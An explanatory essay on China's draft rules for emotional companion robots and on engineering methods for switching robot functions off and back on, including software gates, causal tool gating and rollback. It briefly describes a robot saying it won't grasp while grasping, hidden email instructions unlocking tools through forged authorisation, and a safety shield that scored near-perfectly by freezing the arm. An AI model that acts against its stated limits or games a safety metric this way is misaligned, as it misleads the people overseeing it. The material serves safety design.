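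The clear commercial target is UBTech, a Shenzhen company that in June launched lifelike companions with silicone skin. According to Eastern Eye, they can recognise and reproduce more than 20 emotional expressions and states. Clubic reports that the U1 model starts at about 120,000 yuan (nearly €15,000) and that UBTech offers it to single people as a remedy for loneliness, promising unconditional love. ABC Color lists UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot among the manufacturers taking part in drafting the standard. There is good reason to involve manufacturers, because they know what a switch can and can't do inside their own machines, but UBTech has an obvious interest in a narrow definition of "excessive".

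According to Infobae's *Nuevo manual para robots para evitar que los humanos se “enamoren”* (2026), the drafters still have to settle what counts as excessive companionship, how to show that a robot doesn't encourage dependence, and how to verify compliance. The switch is much easier to check than the ban on inducing dependence. An inspector can press a button and see whether the robot stops smiling. To find out whether a robot makes people dependent, somebody would have to follow its users for months and compare them with similar people who had a different robot or none.

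An off switch for a robot's "emotional mode" requires a definition of what the mode includes. If it includes only emotional expression, a robot with the mode off can still read its owner's face. If it also includes emotion recognition and internal states that act like fear, turning it off leaves the robot unable to detect distress and perhaps less cautious around hazards such as hot stoves.

The confirmation requirement has a similar gap. Xinhua's summary applies it to intimate contact, but TRT Haber's *Çin, insanların robotlara aşık olmasını önlemek için yeni kurallar hazırladı* describes it as consent before physical contact in general. On that broader reading, a robot couldn't turn an unconscious person onto their side, because the person couldn't consent. The eventual standard would need an exception for emergencies or a way to consent in advance.

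The proposed switch also differs from a low default because the robot may be as affectionate as its maker likes until somebody presses it. A robot with a low default would show little affection until, say, its owner asked for company. The difference matters most for the people the standard is supposed to protect, because someone who has become dependent on a robot's affection is the least likely to press a switch that ends it. The switch is still useful to a person who finds the robot's manner creepy or wants it to fold a towel without talking. A robot could have both a low default and a switch, with a separate rule about who may turn the emotional mode back on.

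TRT Haber reports that MIIT wants companionship and safety functions, particularly those for older people, to stay available without a payment barrier. A low default makes such a barrier more of a concern, because a manufacturer could sell a robot with its emotional functions off and then charge by the hour for them. The robot would technically meet the requirement for a low default, but its maker would have a reason to encourage the dependence that the standard is meant to prevent.

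### Two other sets of Chinese rules

The science ministry published its own guidelines on research and development of intelligent robots on 30 November, two days before MIIT's announcement. 温 (2026), in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*, reports that under the guidelines, developers of robots for emotional interaction or long-term companionship should assess the risks that users will become attached, depend on the relationship or find it hard to leave. They should provide ways to exit an interaction and to end the relationship. They must not optimise the robot for longer use or stronger attachment.

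This last requirement deals with a problem that an off switch can't solve. Suppose a company trains a companion robot to keep people talking, and the owner turns off its emotional mode. The robot no longer sighs when she gets up to leave, but it may have learned to ask an interesting question at that moment or to save the end of a story for tomorrow. The training objective shaped all of the robot's behaviour, including tactics like these that display no feeling, and the switch turns off only the part that somebody labelled emotional.

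The guidelines also come close to describing graded modes. According to IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*, a robot's degree of autonomy should be an important basis for grading its risk and deciding how closely people must supervise it, and developers should repeat the risk assessment when they increase the autonomy. A home robot might change mode 20 times a day, which is too often for a new assessment each time, so its developer would have to assess the most permissive mode in advance, along with the ways the robot can enter it.

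The older rules, on human-like AI interaction services, are already law. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide, reports that five government departments issued them on 10 April 2026 and that they took effect on 15 July. TRT Haber reports that they cover companion apps and language models that imitate human interaction, require parental consent for children under 14 and bar everyone under 18 from virtual partners. The state has therefore removed this function for minors, whether or not anyone switches it off.

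According to Thanh Niên's *Trung Quốc đặt ranh giới đạo đức trong phát triển robot* (2026), the July rules also require platforms to detect psychological crises so that they can intervene in time. This requires emotion recognition. The draft rules were more explicit. According to insider.gr's *Κίνα*, which follows Reuters, they would have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to act if they found extreme emotions or addictive behaviour. A companion robot that talks through an online AI service might have to comply with the July rules and, eventually, with the humanoid standard. It would then have to be able to stop acting emotional on command and still detect when its user is in crisis.

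### Dependence and manipulation

According to TRT Haber, MIIT argues for limiting emotional functions because distorted emotional ties between people and robots threaten dignity and physical and mental wellbeing. The worry is plausible, but hardly anyone has lived with an expressive humanoid long enough to test it, so the nearest evidence comes from chatbots.

Fang and colleagues, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. In all three groups, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The voice versions at first seemed to do better than text on loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank with heavy use, particularly for the neutral voice. The link with heavy use is only a correlation,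 and lonely people may simply talk more. Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that a neutral voice prevents dependence. The amount of use may matter more than the chatbot's manner, in which case limiting how long a robot chats would do more good than turning off its emotional expression. The results might differ for robots, because they can physically touch people.

Manipulation depends more on recognizing emotion than on expressing it. A robot that detects when its owner is lonely could pick those evenings to mention a more expensive subscription. Turning off its emotional expression would make the offer less charming, but the timing would still make it exploitative. A robot with an expressive face and no emotion recognition could still try to coax its owner, but it couldn't time its attempts for when they were likely to work.

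So a single switch for "emotion" suits neither problem well. To prevent manipulation, it is better to restrict what the robot may do with its estimate of a person's feelings. For example, it might use the estimate to decide whether to call for help, but never to decide when to ask for money. Restricting use is harder than switching a function off, because somebody has to keep the estimate from reaching the software that handles sales.

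### Whether the robot itself might feel something

Another reason for switching off emotional functions is uncertainty about whether machines with emotion-like states could have experiences. This uncertainty applies most directly to emotional functions used for internal control. A variable that rises with damage and changes everything the robot does might give a slight reason to suspect feeling, whereas a painted smile gives none.

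*Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, a paper on the architecture of such systems, asks whether a machine can use emotion-like control without the features that major theories associate with consciousness. It takes four design constraints from those theories:

- R1 rules out unrestricted broadcast. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Under R1, a fear-like signal may slow the robot's legs, but it may not reach speech, memory and planning all together.
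- R2 rules out metarepresentation, meaning that the robot has no representation of its own states as states. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in it. Under R2, the robot can have a high fear variable, but nothing in it represents the fact that it is afraid.
- R3 rules out autobiographical consolidation. The robot may use records of similar past situations to choose an action, but it may not combine them into a lasting story about itself.
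- R4 bounds learning. Without this limit, a robot could gradually acquire through training the features that the designer had left out.

The paper presents a small architecture that meets all four constraints and still has emotion-like control. Current needs produce one set of signals, memories of similar situations produce another, and together they influence which action the system chooses. The need signals serve a similar function to Kismet's drives.

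R1 and R2 would be much harder to satisfy in a home robot run by a large AI model. Its planner works from a description of the situation, and an engineer might well include a line such as "fear level: high" for the planner to consider. The model can then use that line in planning, mention it to the owner and write it to memory, which weakens R1, probably R2, and possibly R3. Companionship also makes R3 harder to satisfy, because owners like a companion that remembers a trip to the seaside as something the two of them did together. Remembering a simple preference, such as milk in the owner's tea, is much less of a problem for R3.

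Meeting the constraints lowers the risk only as those theories describe it. Integrated information theory, for example, ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure, so under that theory, software that meets the constraints wouldn't be reassuring. The constraints are also stronger than a switch because they determine what gets built. If a robot's internal states did involve experience, switching them on for an hour each evening would create that experience every evening, and switching them off would affect a being with interests. A designer who takes that possibility seriously has more reason to leave the states out than to make them optional.

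The computer scientist Joanna Bryson reaches a similar practical conclusion for different reasons. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argues that robots are tools that people own and design, and that people shouldn't build robots they would owe anything to. On her view, emotions that a designer can add or remove give a robot no moral status. Despite the title, which has put many people off, her concern is for humans, who may waste care on machines or let manufacturers shift their own responsibility onto a product.

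Being able to add or remove an emotional function doesn't by itself settle whether a robot's suffering matters. An anaesthetist can remove a patient's pain and let it return, and the pain still matters while it lasts. If a designer could install real suffering, the designer would be more blameworthy because it was optional, but the suffering would matter no less. Bryson's advice not to build robots that might suffer is still sensible, since nobody has to build them.

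Tony Prescott, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, disagrees with Bryson about whether robots are just tools. His paper *Robots Are Not Just Tools* (2017) responds to a set of British principles for robotics, which Bryson helped write and which describe robots as tools. Prescott accepts that most present robots are little more than that, but he expects some future ones to combine the properties of machines with psychological capacities that people had thought only living things could have. He also argues that people will treat robots as more than tools even when the robots are obviously machines.

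Prescott's claim about people is more immediately useful because it casts doubt on MIIT's continuous identification. A buyer who has chosen a U1's face and paid for it knows it is a robot. A light on its collar would prevent deception, which is worth doing, but it probably wouldn't prevent attachment.

### What people lose

The case for leaving emotional functions on is strongest in elder care. Global Times' *How large is China's companion robot market?* describes a nursing home in Shenzhen that has used robots since 2019. One of them, a small UBTech robot called Wukong, listens to a resident's story from her youth, briefly sums up her feelings and offers some comfort. Wang Yuanyuan, the home's vice president, says the robots are increasingly important for psychological counselling and daily companionship, and can significantly ease old people's loneliness by listening to their stories.

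This account comes from a manager praising her own institution in a state newspaper, and it includes no measurements. But it does show that turning emotional functions off would limit some robots much more than others. Another robot in the home delivers supplies, folds clothes, tidies tables, and chats when residents want to. It could still do most of its job with its emotional mode off, while Wukong would have almost nothing left to do.

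Taking emotional functions away can also hurt people who have grown used to them. In December 2024, the American company Embodied told owners of Moxie, its companion robot for children, that the company was closing. The robot, which cost about $800, was expected to stop working because it relied on Embodied's servers. Embodied gave parents a letter they could use to explain this to their children, and later released software that let owners with technical skills keep the robot running. A child who lost Moxie lost the whole robot, so the case is better evidence of the risk of depending on a company than of the effects of switching off emotional functions.

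The chatbot Replika is a closer comparison, because in February 2023 its maker blocked erotic role-play but left the rest of its behaviour running. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that users felt their companion was no longer the same individual, and that this feeling was associated with mourning and a lower opinion of the new version. China has since had a larger withdrawal of the same sort. Clubic reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent suspended the virtual-boyfriend functions of their chatbots Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao after the July rules.

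Turning off a robot's emotional mode could provoke the same reaction, especially if someone other than the user does it. Suppose a daughter thinks her father is too fond of his robot and turns its emotional mode off. To him, his companion of two years suddenly seems cold. The robot could soften this by explaining what has changed and by keeping its name, its ordinary voice and its memory of his preferences. Fading out the emotional displays over several weeks might be kinder still, but a one-touch control should still work immediately for users who want that. The fade would therefore need to be a separate option, perhaps as part of the procedure that the science ministry's guidelines call for when ending a relationship.

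A low default avoids some of this harm. If the robot shows no affection most of the time, the absence of affection isn't a loss, and the owner never comes to see constant affection as its normal character. But occasional affection might also be more compelling. Gambling machines hold people's attention partly because the rewards are occasional and unpredictable, and a robot that showed affection now and then, for reasons its owner couldn't see, might have a similar effect. It would be safer for the robot to show affection when the owner asks for it, or at regular times.

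### Noticing distress without displaying emotion

A robot can recognise emotion without expressing any. In a machine built like Kismet, the engineer would disconnect the face and leave the microphone and the classifier running. In a robot where one large model both hears the speaker's tone and produces the reply, the separation is less clean. Telling the model to answer neutrally changes how it speaks, but sympathy can slip back in through its choice of words. (How firmly software can hold a function off is a problem in its own right.)

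The robot then has to act on what it notices. In household-work mode, the home humanoid recognises only distress. When it does, it could stop folding, ask a plain question ("Do you want me to call somebody?") and place the call if the answer is yes. It doesn't need to look sad. Some people would find this cold, and a person in despair may respond better to a gentle voice, so a designer might let the robot become more expressive for a while when it detects a crisis. This would be sensible, but it would also teach some users that crying makes the robot affectionate.

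Recognising only distress also intrudes less on privacy than recognising emotion in general. A distress detector can run on the robot itself, give a yes or no answer and discard the sound immediately. A general emotion recogniser might build up a record of when its owner is bored, flirtatious or angry, which would be valuable to advertisers and burglars as well as to the owner's doctor. The science ministry's guidelines include a principle of minimum necessity for personal data, which is least privilege applied to information. Under this principle, a robot that only has to decide whether to call for help shouldn't keep a record of its owner's moods.

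Even a narrow detector will produce many false alarms, because real crises are rare. Suppose that one hour in 500 includes serious distress, and that the detector catches 90% of those hours but wrongly reports distress in 2% of the others. In 500 hours it produces, on average, 0.9 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so only about one alarm in 12 is real. These rates are invented, but any fairly good detector of a rare event has the same problem. If each alarm goes straight to a relative or a nurse, most reports will be about people who aren't in serious distress, such as someone watching a sad film. Asking the person first is easy and removes many of the false alarms, but it fails if the person can't answer or doesn't want help.

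The person also has to know that the recogniser is running. Someone who presses a button marked "emotions off" and sees the robot's face go blank will reasonably conclude that it has stopped reading theirs. If recognition stays on, the owner has less insight into what the robot is doing, because its reactions used to show what it had noticed. Separate controls for what the robot shows and what it observes would be less misleading, with a visible sign for the second.

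MIIT's plan, as unwire.hk describes it, would require robots to activate protection automatically in private situations, encrypt biometric data and delete stored data within a set time. Automatic protection could conflict with detecting distress. The bathroom is the most private room in the house, but it is also one of the places where an old person is most likely to fall, and a robot that stops sensing there would miss the fall. A robot that keeps its camera off in the bathroom and listens only for a thud or a cry would be somewhat less accurate but much more private, which is probably the right tradeoff for most people.

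In a care home, the robot would also see and hear the staff, who can't leave the room to avoid it. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. A system that only detects distress in residents might fall within the exception, but one that also registers how irritable a nurse sounds probably wouldn't.

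## Keeping a function switched off and restoring it

A designer can switch off the home humanoid's grasping by instructing the AI model not to grasp, by putting a separate program between the model and the motors to block grasping commands, or by cutting the power to the hands. The method determines whether the hand closes if the planner commands it to pick up the owner's empty cup in conversation mode, which forbids grasping.

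The easiest way to keep a function switched off is an instruction. The designer adds a line such as "do not pick anything up" to the text the model works from and removes it when the mode changes. But the line works only while the model follows it, and the mode exists partly because models make mistakes. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, cite a benchmark in which even the most cautious AI planner for robots refused only 10% of hazardous tasks. Current models probably do better, but an instruction can't guarantee that the function stays off unless the model follows it every time.

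*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that a refusal in words is useless if the model can still start the action through another channel, such as generated code. For example, a robot could tell its owner that it isn't allowed to touch a cup while picking it up.

A software gate is a separate program that receives the model's requests and passes on only those that the current mode permits. It works even when the model is wrong or has been tricked. Qin and colleagues report that RoboGuard, another team's filter for plans written by language models, cut the share of unsafe plans that robots carried out from 92% to under 2.5%. A gate needs correct rules and accurate information about the robot, and it must check requests on every route to the motors, including the direct route from the planner to System 0 described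 in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*.

Cutting the power also protects against errors in the gate. Software can't close the hand when its motors have no current. The same approach works for connections. For example, a switch can physically disconnect the camera. Yang and colleagues want force limits and collision protection that the AI model can't override, backed by hardware interlocks and brakes that engage when something fails.

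But cutting power to a part switches off every function that uses it. The arm motors that lift a laundry basket also make the small gestures that conversation mode allows, and the microphone that picks up a sad voice also picks up the sound of a fall. Losing power can also be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, and Yang and colleagues note that stopping at once can cause harm if the robot is carrying something or touching a person.

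| Method | What has to work | If the model errs | How finely it separates functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The model's obedience | Nothing else stops the action | Very finely, down to a tone of voice |
| Software gate | The gate's rules, its inputs, and its control of every route | The gate blocks the request if its rules cover the case | By skill, speed, force or place |
| Power or connection cut | The switch, and brakes where a part could fall | The part can't act | Only by whole parts |

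In rest mode, the robot is seated with its joints braked, so power to its arms and legs can be cut. Conversation and household work use the same motors in different ways, so they need a gate. Including the restriction in the planner's instructions still helps, because otherwise the planner will keep proposing actions that the gate blocks. For some functions, an instruction may be the only practical method. For example, a gate that kept sympathy out of a robot's choice of words would have to evaluate every sentence.

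Layers also protect less than multiplying their failure rates would imply, because they often fail together. A model that fails to follow an instruction once in 100 cases and a gate that misses one bad request in 25 would fail together once in 2,500 cases if their failures were independent. But if the planner and the gate rely on the same camera, a glass door that the camera can't see can cause both to fail.

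### One request through a software gate

In the design of Qin and colleagues, the model can't command the motors. It can only request a capability package, which is a skill bundled with a description that the gate can read. Their example is a package for grasping an object:

| Field | Entry for grasping |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Which object, and how the hand should take it |
| Preconditions | Object visible, arm ready |
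| Postcondition | Object secured |
| Permission needed | Manipulation |
| Risk | Medium |
| Way back | Release the object and retract the arm |
| Environments | Simulation, or a real robot with a guard |

Suppose the owner asks the home humanoid to put a mug away. The planner sends a request that specifies the grasping package, the mug and the intended grip. The gate handles the request in four steps.

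1. Admission. The gate checks that the package exists, that its description covers the present environment, and that the robot currently holds the manipulation permission. It can accept the request, reject it, postpone it or refer it to a person. In conversation mode the permission would be missing, and the request would end here.
2. Policy check. The gate compares the details with its limits on force, speed, place and number of attempts. It can allow, modify or deny the request, or refer it to a person. Modifying is especially useful because the robot can grasp the mug more slowly and gently when somebody is near, without making a new plan.
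3. Monitoring. A runtime monitor watches the movement. In Qin and colleagues' worked example, a person walks up to the robot during a grasp. The gate pauses the arm, asks for human supervision, and lets the grasp continue once the person has moved away.
4. Recovery. If the grasp fails, the gate can allow a limited number of retries, return the robot to an earlier safe state, switch it to a lower-risk mode, or call a person. It records every decision.

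Qin and colleagues group the limits into sets called environment profiles, with one each for simulation, a restricted real robot, spaces shared with people, and testing. Each operating mode could also be a set of limits. The gate would load the low-capability set unless there was a reason to load another, and changing modes would leave the AI model unchanged.

The "way back" field needs more care than the example suggests. Releasing the object and retracting the arm is fine for a towel on a table, but it would spill a full mug held over somebody's lap. The package describes the skill in general, so the gate would also have to account for what the hand is holding and where.

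Yang and colleagues set stricter conditions for what they call runtime admission. Before a function runs, the system should verify six things:

- that the function suits the task
- that the robot's identity, configuration and health are as expected
- that the surroundings are suitable
- that the necessary permissions and human supervision are in place
- that monitoring, protection and a fallback are available
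- that the evidence for the function's safety still applies

The system may then allow the function, restrict it, deny it or refer the decision to a person, and it must keep checking while the function runs. For example, it might slow down a skill that engineers tested in an empty workspace when a person is nearby, and deny the skill after an important sensor fails.

The last two conditions go beyond the fields in the grasping package. If the owner fits a new gripper, the description still reads "arm ready", but the tests on the old gripper no longer show that the grasp is safe. For now, the evidence condition would also prevent the home humanoid from lifting a fallen person.

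#### What the gate caught in simulation

Qin and colleagues tested their gate in simulation on a robot arm with a mobile base, running 1,000 trials for each method. In about half of the trials, the model requested something it wasn't authorised to do. The gate stopped 96.2% of these requests, while a simpler set of fixed rules stopped 59.5%. Two other filters, modelled on earlier systems, matched the gate exactly at this stage. The gate blocked no legitimate requests, but Qin and colleagues attribute this to the unusually clear line between permitted and forbidden actions in the simulation.

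They also prove that no request can reach the motors without passing both admission and the policy check. The proof assumes that the gate controls the only route to the motors, so it covers how the system is connected but not whether the gate's decisions are right. In the trials, the gate approved 17 unauthorised requests, some of them for known skills in the wrong environment. If a robot's planner made one unauthorised request a week and 3.8% got through, about two would succeed each year. The rate in a real home could be much higher or lower.

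Once a movement had started, the monitor detected 61.3% of violations. This figure mostly reflects the fixed chances of detection that Qin and colleagues set for the four environments (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9), which average 0.6. It therefore can't show how well a monitor with real sensors would do.

The monitor detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, because it looked for people only under the profile for shared spaces. A home is nearly always a shared space, so the home humanoid should watch for people in every mode that allows movement. A designer who stores modes as separate sets of rules could easily leave that rule out of one.

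### Recomputing the available skills at each step

A gate of this kind blocks a dangerous skill only after the model requests it. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose hiding the skill until the task needs it. Their method, risk-aware causal gating, applies to AI agents that use software tools, such as functions for reading email or moving money.

Each tool is described by what must be true before it can run, what becomes true afterwards, how risky it is, and what authorisation it needs. At every step, the method finds the tools that lie on a shortest path from the current state to the goal. It shows the model a risky tool only if the tool is on such a path and the authorisation is already in place. An agent summarising an email is never given the tool for sending one, so it cannot forward the owner's files even if the message contains a hidden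 instruction to do so.

"Shortest" includes a penalty for risk. The method picks the path $\pi$ with the lowest score

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \sum_{i \in \pi} c_i + \lambda \sum_{i \in \pi} r_i$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of step $i$, usually 1, and $r_i$ is 0 for low risk, 1 for medium and 4 for high. The operator chooses $\lambda$, which sets how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid a risk.

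In a robot version, the owner might ask for a jar while standing in front of the shelf. The robot can reach past her in one high-risk step, or take three low-risk steps by asking her to move, waiting until she has, and then reaching. With $\lambda = 0$, the scores are 1 and 3, so the robot reaches past her. With $\lambda = 2$, Iyer and Babu's default, they are 9 and 3, so it asks her to move. The choice changes at $\lambda = 0.5$.

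On Iyer and Babu's own benchmark, the method eliminated unauthorised exposure of risky tools and the risky calls that hidden instructions were meant to trigger, while agents still completed the tasks that needed authorisation. The pattern held across seven commercial and open models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. The protection failed when an attacker could forge the authorisation. If the text of an email can set "recipient confirmed" to true, a malicious email can unlock the sending tool. A home robot would have the same weakness if it accepted "yes, go ahead" from a voice on the television.

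All of this evidence comes from software agents, and the method would need changes before it could run a robot. In Iyer and Babu's model, the agent adds established facts but never removes them. That may be adequate for a short email task, but "the owner has moved away from the shelf" can become false within a second, so facts about people would have to expire quickly. An email tool can also be removed between two calls without harm, but a robot that loses its grasping skill after picking up a jar is left holding it. The robot's set of skills would therefore have to include a safe way to finish whatever it has begun.

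Hiding a tool is also no stronger than instructing the model not to use it, unless something blocks the call. Iyer and Babu assume that the system refuses any call to a hidden tool, even if the model guesses its name. The method doesn't stop the model from using a permitted skill badly, such as grasping with too much force, so a robot would still need the policy check.

The principle behind this approach, least privilege, has wide support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on AI agents puts least privilege first among "ten foundational principles for managing agentic risk", which also include runtime assurance and interruptibility. The principles concern AI agents in general, and Bengio and colleagues caution that the practices and evidence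 behind them vary considerably in maturity.

Least privilege does not specify how often a robot's privileges should change. Yang and colleagues grant them by role, so a household robot could keep its grasping skill all day. Causal gating can change the available skills every few seconds. Operating modes fall in between. A robot could combine modes with causal gating by letting the mode set the maximum and recomputing the available skills within it. More frequent changes leave fewer idle skills that could be misused by accident or by an attacker, but they also create more moments when the robot can lose a skill it is still using.

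### A shield that scored well by stopping the robot

Causal gating and the simulated gate both look promising in theory, but Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) report problems with a safety shield they built and checked carefully in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*.

The shield screened every movement command for simulated robot arms. The researchers ran six tasks, such as picking up an object, stacking blocks and using two arms to put a peg in a hole. Each task had 50 episodes with the shield on and 50 with it off. During the episodes, they injected bursts of unsafe commands that moved the arm too fast, pushed it towards the edge of the workspace, or drove it hard downwards.

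| Task | Violations, shield off | Violations, shield on | Reduction | Commands replaced with zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 7,806 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Place | 9,165 | 70 | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Stack | 10,072 | 0 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Fit a nut on a peg | 8,469 | 152 | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| Sort several objects | 8,847 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Two-arm peg in hole | 6,099 | 3,973 | 34.9% | 75.1% |

As the last column shows, the shield achieved the reductions of 98.2% to 100% on the single-arm tasks by stopping the arm. Whenever the arm came near a forbidden zone, the shield replaced the whole command with zeros, so the arm stayed where it was. The zone was meant to be a 10-centimetre square, but the software added an 8-centimetre margin on every side, making it a 26-centimetre square in the middle of the space the arm had to work in.

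No robot completed any task with the shield on, but this is weak evidence that the shield was paralysing the robot. Five of the six tasks also had a success rate of zero with the shield off, and four of them used untrained control modules. On the two-arm task, success fell from 2% to 0%, a difference of one episode out of 50. The share of commands that the shield set to zero is much better evidence.

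The two-arm task also exposed a gap in the shield, which checked only the first arm's position and so let through commands that drove the second arm out of bounds. A humanoid has two arms, two legs, a torso and a head, and a limit that covers only the right hand would not stop the left elbow from hitting somebody.

In the original test program, the shield also tried to read the arm's position under a name that the simulator never used, so it used the origin instead. The origin was inside the forbidden zone, so the shield blocked everything, wherever the arm was. The researchers corrected this for the tests in the table, but the badly placed zone still stopped the arm. The shield's "force limit", labelled in newtons, limited the size of the movement command, so it acted as a second speed limit and didn't measure force. A household-work mode with this fault could list a safe maximum force and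 still let the robot press as hard as its motors allowed.

Qin and colleagues suggest two simple checks that would have caught the main errors. One sends the shield a movement known to be safe and confirms that the shield allows it. The other compares the position the shield receives with the position the simulator reports.

The scoring was at fault as well, since the original test counted violations and ignored whether the robot did its job. Yang and colleagues propose a measure that counts both:

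$$\text{safe-success rate} = \frac{\text{trials completed without an unacceptable violation}}{\text{all trials}}$$

The shielded arm scores zero on this. A low operating mode needs the same double test, and the tester should check the permitted functions as well as the forbidden ones. For conversation mode, the tester should confirm that the robot can't grasp and that it can still turn its head and wave.

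### Restoring a function after a gap

A house may change while a function is switched off, whether for an hour or a month. A child may have come home from school, or somebody may have moved the chair that used to mark a clear path. The robot's memory may also be wrong in ways that it can't detect from its current position. For example, it might have recorded at two o'clock that the gate at the top of the stairs was closed, and someone may have opened it since.

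Yang and colleagues recommend putting a time limit on state estimates, planned movements and permissions, and restricting the robot when any of them expires. The limits have to differ because a map of the walls is good for months, the position of the stair gate perhaps for minutes, and the position of a toddler for less than a second. Before resuming household work, the robot would look again at anything whose limit has passed. An owner's consent to a heavy lift yesterday shouldn't count today.

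The emotional functions have the same problem. Suppose the affective subsystem has been off since Monday and the owner's sister died on Wednesday. If the owner turns it back on at the weekend, the robot might greet her with a cheerful remark about the birthday party her sister was planning. It would do better to start with a neutral manner and treat its last estimate of the owner's mood as out of date.

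#### A task that somebody interrupted

An interruption to household work can leave a drawer open, a towel half folded or a pan on the heat. To resume, the robot can check the preconditions in its capability package against the current situation and choose a step that fits. This is better than the simplest method, which is to store the number of the last completed step and carry on with the next, because that fails if the owner has folded the towel in the meantime. Yang and colleagues propose that the robot look again and, if necessary, replan, take a new grip, recalibrate or wait for a person to inspect it. It should resume only after the cause of the interruption has gone and its authority has been renewed, and it shouldn't keep trying indefinitely.

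A handover can also undo a task that is already finished. *Evolving Skill Modules* describes a two-arm peg task in which four control modules took turns according to a clock. The arms got the peg properly into the hole in 58 of 120 episodes, but it was still there at the end in only 4. One module would put the peg in, the clock would pass control to the next module, and that module would move the peg out again.

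The researchers then changed one rule so that, once the peg was in, the module in control kept control until the end. With this change, the arms reached the goal in 56 of 120 episodes, and the peg stayed in place in 32. All four sets of trained modules improved. Four sets are too few for statistical significance, and the modules were switching within a task, not returning after a long period off. But the mechanism is clear, and it could easily occur in a home robot. If a timer ends household work at six o'clock, the robot may let go of a shelf that it has just lifted into place and that nobody has screwed in yet.

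The fix is to give each function a condition for stopping as well as one for starting. For holding a shelf, the stopping condition would be that the shelf supports itself or that a person has taken the weight. (How a robot keeps its balance when one controller replaces another is a separate and harder problem.)

#### A function that is nearly always off

A robot's emergency help function may stay switched off for a year. During that time a joint can wear, a sensor can drift and a brake can start to stick, and nobody will notice because the robot isn't using them. People check smoke alarms by pressing a test button, and a robot could run a similar test by standing up once a week, moving its arms slowly through their range and comparing its sensors. It would have to leave its lowest mode for a few minutes, preferably when the room is empty, but this is worthwhile because it can reveal a stuck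 brake before anybody has fallen.

### When another module has changed

Software updates can also break a function while it is switched off. Suppose the emergency skill for steadying a person calls the grasping module, and the manufacturer replaces that module while the skill is off. The skill may no longer work, even though it hasn't changed.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, propose four compatibility checks for any new version of a robot's skill. Applied to the new grasping module, they would work like this:

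- The interface check tests whether other software can still call the module. It would fail if the old version expected a force in newtons and the new one expects a percentage of the maximum.
- The policy check tests whether the existing limits still restrain it. A version that also uses the second arm might escape limits written for one.
- The behavioural check looks for undesirable changes in what the robot does, for example a faster route that passes close to people's faces.
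- The recovery check tests whether the robot can still stop safely and return to a fallback. A new grip might hold better but take three seconds to release.

A version that passes runs first in an isolated test and then in "shadow", which normally means that it receives live data and proposes actions while the old version keeps control. The system then activates and monitors it, and returns to the old version if the new one behaves incorrectly.

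The researchers simulated six rounds of upgrades with 15 random seeds. Installing every new version directly gave a task success rate of 72.9%, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With the checks, success was 67.4% and there were no unsafe activations, which seems a good trade for 5.5 percentage points. Shadow running was worthwhile, since it exposed 40% of upgrade regressions that the isolated test had missed. Returning to the old version worked in 79.8% of the cases where behaviour drifted after activation.

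These results concern new versions, but a function that returns unchanged after the functions it works with have been upgraded needs the same four checks, because any of them can fail when either side of a connection changes. The manufacturer should therefore test an update against every function that depends on the updated software, including those that are switched off. The robot could also store versions in tested sets, so that rolling back restores the old grasping module together with the emergency skill that worked with it.

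Emergency functions also have to pass their checks in advance. In *Evolving Skill Modules*, the test for a new version ran 30 episodes with it and 30 with the old one, and accepted the new version if its average score was no more than 10% worse. The test rejected all 12 versions that the researchers had deliberately damaged, though they had made the damage large enough to ensure this. It also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged versions, with rates from 0% to 50% in different runs. When a towel-folding update is wrongly rejected, the robot just keeps using the old version, but a wrong rejection during an emergency would leave somebody on the floor without help. Running 60 trials at that point would also take far too long.

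Checking only after activation is riskier. The same researchers tried a rule that restored the previous version when performance fell more than 15% below its recent level. It caught 9 of the 12 damaged versions and missed all three in one run. A version that is 10% worse would not trigger the rule, and a home robot may grip a little too hard for months before anyone notices.

### What a software rollback can't undo

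"Rollback" can refer to two operations. A version rollback replaces new software with old software and can restore the files exactly. A physical rollback tries to return the robot and its surroundings to an earlier state, for example by releasing an object and retracting the arm. Restoring an earlier grasping module doesn't undo physical damage caused by the newer one, such as a broken glass.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* argues that a symbolic operation can't undo a physical change, so the robot has to act again to make things safe. This second action has its own risks. To put a hot pan back on the stove, the robot needs its arms, a clear path and room on the stove, any of which may no longer be available. Physical rollback succeeded in only 53.3% of cases in the simulations, but this figure doesn't estimate how real robots would perform, because some skills had no rollback and the researchers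 preset the chance of failure for the rest. Unlike a program's failure to restore a file, a failed rollback can leave an arm stuck in an unsafe position.

The order of operations therefore matters when a robot moves to a lower mode after a mistake. As in ARC's sequence for trouble mid-task, the robot has to put the pan down before it loses the use of its arms. The gate can permit only this movement, at low speed and force, and withdraw the permission once the pan is safe. If the robot can't correct the mistake, it should hold still if that is safe and call a person.

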